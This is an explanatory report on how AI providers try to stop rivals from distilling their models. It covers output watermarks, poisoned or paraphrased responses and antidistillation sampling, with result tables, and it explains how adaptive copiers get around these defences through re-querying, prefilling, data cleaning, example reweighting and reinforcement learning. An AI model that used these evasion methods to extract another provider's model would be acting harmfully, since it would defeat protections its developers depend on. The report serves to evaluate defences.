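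The watermark also came too late for the campaigns that Anthropic has described in most detail, which ran between March and July 2026. Anthropic first applied it to models launched from 2 August. The company has since added it to older models, but text that copiers had already saved remains unmarked.

Anthropic says it introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) also gives this reason and reports that the marking applies worldwide. Anthropic doesn't mention distillation in its explanation, and it relied on account data for its February accusations. No leading provider appears to have said publicly that it uses watermarks to prove distillation.

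Outsiders can't easily check for the mark. Desyatirikov ran a published test that needs no key on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations and found no sign of a watermark. A redesigned test found an unusual pattern in the model's word choices, but the result was formally inconclusive because Claude refused some versions of the prompt much more often than others, which broke a condition set in advance. Desyatirikov found a similar pattern in Sonnet 5 after Anthropic listed it as watermarked, but none in Haiku 4.5, which was also listed. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most likely explanation, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm it.

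Anthropic currently offers its detector to selected organisations, such as regulators, law enforcement and independent researchers. The detector checks text rather than models, so an organisation investigating a suspected student would also need a way to score large amounts of the student's output, as Sander and colleagues did.

### What a positive test would prove

A sound positive result would be strong evidence that marked text, or text from another model that had learned the mark, was in the student's training data. It wouldn't show who collected the text, whether they broke a contract or how much the student gained from it. Account data could help identify who collected it. If Anthropic could show that a lab's employees collected a set of exchanges and that the lab's model reacted unusually strongly to those exchanges, the two findings together would be much more convincing than either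 alone.

A small p-value can still lead to a false accusation. If a provider tests 1,000 innocent models and accuses any with a p-value below 0.001, it should expect to accuse one of them. The same problem arises if it tries many prompts or versions of the test on one model and reports only the lowest p-value. It would be fairer to fix the method and threshold beforehand, and to run the same test on models known to be innocent.

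The provider also controls the key, so it could write watermarked text itself and claim to have found it elsewhere. A court would have more reason to trust the result if an independent expert had held a copy of the key since before the dispute and ran the test on a student model obtained directly from its developer. The accused lab could then challenge the method without receiving the key, which it could use to remove or forge the watermark.

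A rival model calling itself "Claude" is weak evidence that it was trained on Claude's outputs. Many web pages contain conversations with Claude, and a model can learn from them that AI assistants often give that name. The answer might also come from Claude itself, if the company is secretly relaying requests to it, as Moonshot allegedly did. That would be serious, but it wouldn't prove distillation. A copier can also easily delete the name from its training data, so a model that never calls itself Claude may still have been trained on its outputs.

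Reproducing a passage of the teacher's text is not conclusive evidence that a model was trained on it either. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that models can fail to repeat text they trained on and can also produce passages that were never in their training data. A watermark test comes with an estimate of how often chance would produce the result, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often a model that wasn't trained on Claude's outputs calls itself Claude.

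## Testing the defences against copiers who adapt

Most experiments on altered outputs assume a copier that asks each question once, saves the reply unchanged and fine-tunes a student on the result. A real copier can also delete damaged passages, ask again when an answer is wrong, give more weight to the most useful examples and keep training the student afterwards. Most of this happens on the copier's computers, where the provider can't prevent it. A defence may therefore look strong only because the test copier didn't try to get around it. Libon and colleagues point out that this has happened repeatedly in related fields. For example, defences against jailbreaks did well against fixed attacks and then failed once attackers adapted.

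### Nine defences against a simple copier

A simple copier can still show which defences are too weak to use, because a defence that fails against it will also fail against a cleverer one. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) used such a copier to compare nine defences. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, and the student was an older Qwen model with 7 billion. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts (3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests). Jiang applied every defence to the same saved answers, so random variation in the teacher's answers could not affect the comparison.

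Three of the defences paraphrased each answer with a second model, at increasing strength. Three poisoned the data by replacing 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. The other three limited the information in the answers by removing the working or by cutting answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

Jiang scored each defence in two ways:

effectiveness of distillation = student's score with the defence / student's score without it

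cost to users = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence / teacher's score without it)

A provider wants both numbers to be low. The tests were MATH-500; HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems; and MT-Bench, in which a model scores conversations out of 10. The last two columns average the results over the three tests.

| Defence | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval+ (%) | MT-Bench | Effectiveness of distillation | Cost to users |
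|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 1.00 | – |
| Light paraphrasing | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Medium paraphrasing | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 1.01 | 0.07 |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
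| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 512-token limit | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 1,024-token limit | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Removing the working was the only defence that made a large difference, and only in mathematics, where it cut the student's score by more than half. Poisoning slightly lowered the conversation scores, and more poison lowered them further. Paraphrasing had no consistent effect, and the heaviest paraphrasing gave the best mathematics score in the table. No defence clearly reduced programming ability. The highest and lowest programming scores are only eight problems apart, so chance could explain the differences. Jiang suggests that code is hard to protect because a finished program already contains the method for solving the problem.

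Some defences did more harm to customers than to the copier. When 30% of the answers were wrong, the teacher's mathematics score fell by almost a quarter, while the student's barely changed. Paraphrasing lowered the teacher's programming score by 9% to 12%, because the paraphrasing model sometimes broke working code.

The result for removing the working is harder to interpret. Removing it reduced the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%, although deleting the steps from a finished solution should leave the final answer unchanged. Perhaps the procedure also deleted many of the answers. If so, the student trained on damaged data, and the test makes removing the working alone look both more protective and more harmful to the teacher's accuracy than it is.

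The effectiveness score also doesn't account for the student's score before distillation. Suppose a student scores 60% before distillation, 68% after ordinary distillation and 61% with a defence. The defence has prevented seven-eighths of the gain, but its effectiveness score is 61/68, or about 0.90, which looks like failure. Jiang's student may have had little to gain in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues' Qwen student, also with 7 billion weights, scored 71.2% on MATH-500 without any fine-tuning, more than Jiang's student scored after undefended distillation. Jiang's experiment is therefore good evidence that these defences don't make a capable student much worse, but weaker evidence that they can't stop a student from learning something new.

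### More questions and cleaner data

Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies what the copier can do. They describe a copier by three things:

- the query budget *Q*, the number of requests it can send
- the data budget *D*, the number of different questions it has
- the interface, meaning what the API lets it send and what it returns.

Good questions are hard to write, but asking one again takes only another request. A copier with 5,000 questions and 10,000 requests can ask every question twice, or ask again only where the first answer was wrong. Earlier tests did not cover this, because they assumed that the number of questions (*Q*) equalled the number of requests (*D*).

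One study tested a single defence, antidistillation sampling, which steers the teacher model towards words that should harm a student model trained on its output. The study used the same models as the defence's inventors and 5,231 school-level mathematics problems, and considered only settings that left the teacher at least 70% accurate.

Deleting repeated text from the saved responses was enough for the student to gain from distillation at every defence setting, without any extra requests. Asking again after wrong answers added little when the total number of requests stayed the same. With twice as many requests, the copier almost completely overcame the three mildest settings.

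Honest users would also need more requests, because the defence makes the teacher less accurate. If a teacher's chance of answering correctly fell from 90% to 70%, for example, a user would need an average of about 1.4 attempts to get a correct answer instead of 1.1. Libon and colleagues therefore gave the copier as many requests per question as an honest user would need. At the defence's stronger settings, this was enough for the student to recover almost completely. A request limit low enough to stop this copier would also stop customers who only wanted correct answers.

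The researchers then tested the defence on an API that allows prefilling, which lets the user write the beginning of the model's response. Starting each response with a single ordinary word raised the student's accuracy by about 5 percentage points compared with an API without prefilling, and required no extra requests. With more queries, the student almost fully recovered at every setting. The defence mainly changes words where the teacher is unsure what to write next, and a fixed beginning makes the rest more predictable, so a provider that offers prefilling could weaken its own defence. DeepSeek's API offers it, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

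### Learning more from the useful examples

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, gave the copier no extra requests at all. Their adaptive student estimated how much each saved response would help it on separate problems and gave the helpful ones more weight in training. They tested this against antidistillation sampling and a cheaper defence of their own, called Product-of-Experts. It chooses each token *x* with a probability in proportion to

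*p*(*x*; teacher)^(1−*γ*) · *p*(*x*; proxy)^*γ*,

where the proxy is a small model standing in for the copier's student. A higher *γ* makes the teacher write more like the proxy, so its responses contain less that a student doesn't already know. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the time the teacher needs compared with normal.

| Test | Defence | Teacher | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time |
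|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6 |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9 |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5, no more than it lowered the teacher's. A provider relying on the ordinary test would have chosen the defence that takes more computing time and protects slightly less against a copier who adapts. Allouah and colleagues consider these results a minimum for what an adaptive copier could achieve, since theirs could not choose its questions, ask new ones or rewrite the responses.

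Some defences have held up better. When a copier gave extra weight to the key steps in Ma and colleagues' rewritten traces, its student did even worse than with ordinary training, perhaps because those steps contained the damage. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) alters the style of the traces, and a paraphrasing program did not remove the effect. But the paper calls that program a "legacy" attack, and a Chinese lab would have much better language models for cleaning its data.

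*Hiding in Plain Sight* shows why a defence should be scored against the copier's most successful method. Against antidistillation sampling, a copier who asked several times and kept selected correct responses raised its student's accuracy from 7.9% to about 11%. Against the paper's own defence, which removes influential parts of the reasoning, the best method raised accuracy only from 11.9% to just over 11.9%. The paper's defence was harder to get around, but it still left the copier with a slightly better student than antidistillation sampling did. Each result came from one training run, so a one-point difference could be chance.

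### What survives reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues tested whether the damage from antidistillation sampling lasts when the copier then trains the student with reinforcement learning. The three strengths they tested reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. All three made a student with half a billion weights worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on the two milder versions had almost caught up with the one trained on unaltered responses. They also did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the copier still benefited from the altered data. The damage from the strongest version lasted, but no customer would pay for a teacher that had lost 86% of its accuracy.

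The finding that easily obtained data can be as useful as full hidden traces came from a simple method. A small open model, with no special training, expanded the summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 into longer reasoning. The comparison with full traces covered only Claude and GPT, and the student models had 3 billion parameters.

Rough or partly damaged reasoning can be almost as useful as the original, because the student only has to learn enough from it to produce some correct solutions, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen. But the experiments used small student models and mathematics problems, which are easy to check. Copying is harder on tasks where no program can score the student's attempts, and errors from damaged data may last longer on those tasks.

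### The cost of reaching a given score

A student's accuracy after a fixed number of responses doesn't show how much a defence hinders a copier who can simply collect more. A better measure is the cost of reaching a given score. Let *C*(*s*) be the lowest total cost at which a copier can produce a student that scores *s* on some test. The strength of a defence at that score is then

*C*(*s*) with the defence / *C*(*s*) without it.

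A test should count everything the copier spends on accounts, requests, data cleaning and training, and should measure the student model's score after all its training.

For example, suppose a copier wants a student that scores 60% on a programming test (all figures here are invented). Without a defence, the copier needs 200,000 responses at 5 cents each, which cost $10,000. A defence then alters the responses so that two teach the student as much as one original. A student trained on 200,000 altered responses might score only 50%, which would look like a success for the provider. But the copier can buy 400,000 responses for $20,000 and still reach 60%. If the copier also spends $500,000 on training, its total cost rises from $510,000 to $520,000, or about 2%.

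If rate limits and a shortage of accounts keep the copier to 4,000 responses a day, the defence also extends collection from 50 days to 100. Because new models appear every few months, that delay could matter more than the extra $10,000.

A defence is much stronger if the copier can't make up for the damage by collecting more data. Ding and colleagues' reordered traces came closer to this, since even a much larger set of them didn't make up for the reordering. If no number of altered responses is enough to reach the target, the copier has to clean the data or find another source. Researchers have to test several amounts of data to tell such a defence from one that only doubles the copier's bill.

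### What providers have measured

Providers mostly publish figures for blocked requests, banned accounts and extracted reasoning, none of which measure what a student model can do. A copier can resend a blocked request from another account, and a ban may only add the price of a replacement account. Anthropic's February report counted exchanges and accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI later estimated that copiers were obtaining less reasoning, which is one kind of data, but those estimates don't measure how much worse the copiers' models become.

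OpenAI's November comparison of summaries with full traces came closer, but it did not show how much more data or reinforcement learning students trained on summaries would need to match those trained on full traces.

Anthropic has also tested its defences by training student models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if the copier collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and its model improves on long tasks in programming, cyberattack or biology. Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from real use to measure how much two defences reduced this improvement. One defence replaces hidden reasoning with a summary. The other uses a small Claude model to shorten the comments Claude writes between tool calls, which can also reveal how Claude is solving a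 problem.

The defences clearly reduced the students' improvement in programming and cyber skills, but the results for biology were mixed. This is the right kind of evidence, but it doesn't show how many more transcripts a copier would need to make up the difference. Javaheri and colleagues note that Anthropic, like academic researchers, didn't train the students further with reinforcement learning before testing them. At the time, only Claude Fable 5 had both defences, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to evade them.

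Providers may also use defences they haven't announced. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of Claude Code's source code that showed Anthropic's API silently added descriptions of invented tools to some sessions. A student model trained on records of those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist. But a copier who noticed the invented names could delete them, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the method made any student model worse.

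No one has yet measured how much the defences a provider actually uses raise the cost of reaching several fixed scores. The test would need a copier who starts with a strong base model, adapts to the defences, and then uses reinforcement learning. A provider could give an outside team a budget and a base model and ask it to copy the provider's model with and without the defences. The team could publish the increase in cost without explaining how it got around them. This would be expensive for the largest models, but even a test with a medium-sized student model would be more informative than another count of banned accounts.

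### Combining defences

Defences can multiply each other's effect if they raise different parts of the copier's cost. Suppose that, in the invented example, bans also triple the price of a response to 15 cents. The 400,000 responses the copier now needs would cost $60,000, six times the original amount. The altered outputs also make the copier easier to detect, because it has to send twice as many requests.

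The defences' effects don't multiply if the copier can avoid one of them. Someone who buys saved transcripts doesn't have to replace banned accounts. The transcripts will still contain any changes the provider makes to everyone's outputs, but probably not those it makes only for suspected copiers.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* combines protection of accounts and outputs by giving different accounts the same random numbers for similar questions. Ordinary distillation raised a Llama student model's score on GSM8K from 43.6% to 73.4%. With the defence, the student reached 62.7%, about two-thirds of the original gain. A student model trained on programming improved from 56.7% to 65.2% with the defence, compared with 72.0% without it. A copier might get around the defence by sending all its similar questions from one account, or by rewording them so that the provider doesn't recognise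 them as similar. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities. They simulated mistakes in the provider's grouping of questions, but not a copier who deliberately caused them.

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that defences applied to one response at a time can work in general, because a mathematician and a copier may ask for the same proof. They favour judging many related requests together and acting while a campaign is still under way. They make an exception for narrow subjects such as cyberattack, where refusing some legitimate requests may be acceptable.

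There is still little evidence on how well the defences work in combination. Jiang tested each defence alone, and Libon and colleagues did not test antidistillation sampling behind an API that also summarises or shortens its responses. The effects could add up or overlap. For instance, a summary might remove the strange passages that were meant to damage the student.

### Switching to another source

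A copier doesn't have to pay the higher cost if it can get similar data elsewhere. In the invented example, one provider's defence raised the cost of data from $10,000 to $20,000. If another provider's responses would bring the student to the same score for $13,000, the copier can switch, and the defence has added only $3,000 to its costs. The strength of a defence therefore depends on the cheapest alternative, including models the defending provider doesn't control. Z.AI made this kind of switch when it moved from Claude Fable to less guarded models.

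API defences don't apply to an open-weight teacher. The copier can run the model without an account, read its full reasoning and obtain its token probabilities, but must supply the chips. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that protecting GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning would make little difference to a copier who already had DeepSeek's R1.

When the best closed model has a skill that open models lack, a copier using an open teacher might not reach the target score however much it spends. Bought transcripts could demonstrate the skill, but the buyer can't choose the questions and may get few examples of the task it cares about. A defence is therefore likely to be most valuable just after a provider releases a model with an unusual ability, before other models catch up.

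Copiers can also keep using the same teacher model and ask it for practice problems or, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, for detailed explanations of how it grades answers. Hiding traces or altering solutions would do little to stop this.

Better defences could also make stealing a model's weights more attractive. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects this incentive to grow as it closes the easier routes. Its current security is not meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and it says no leading AI developer can yet stop them.
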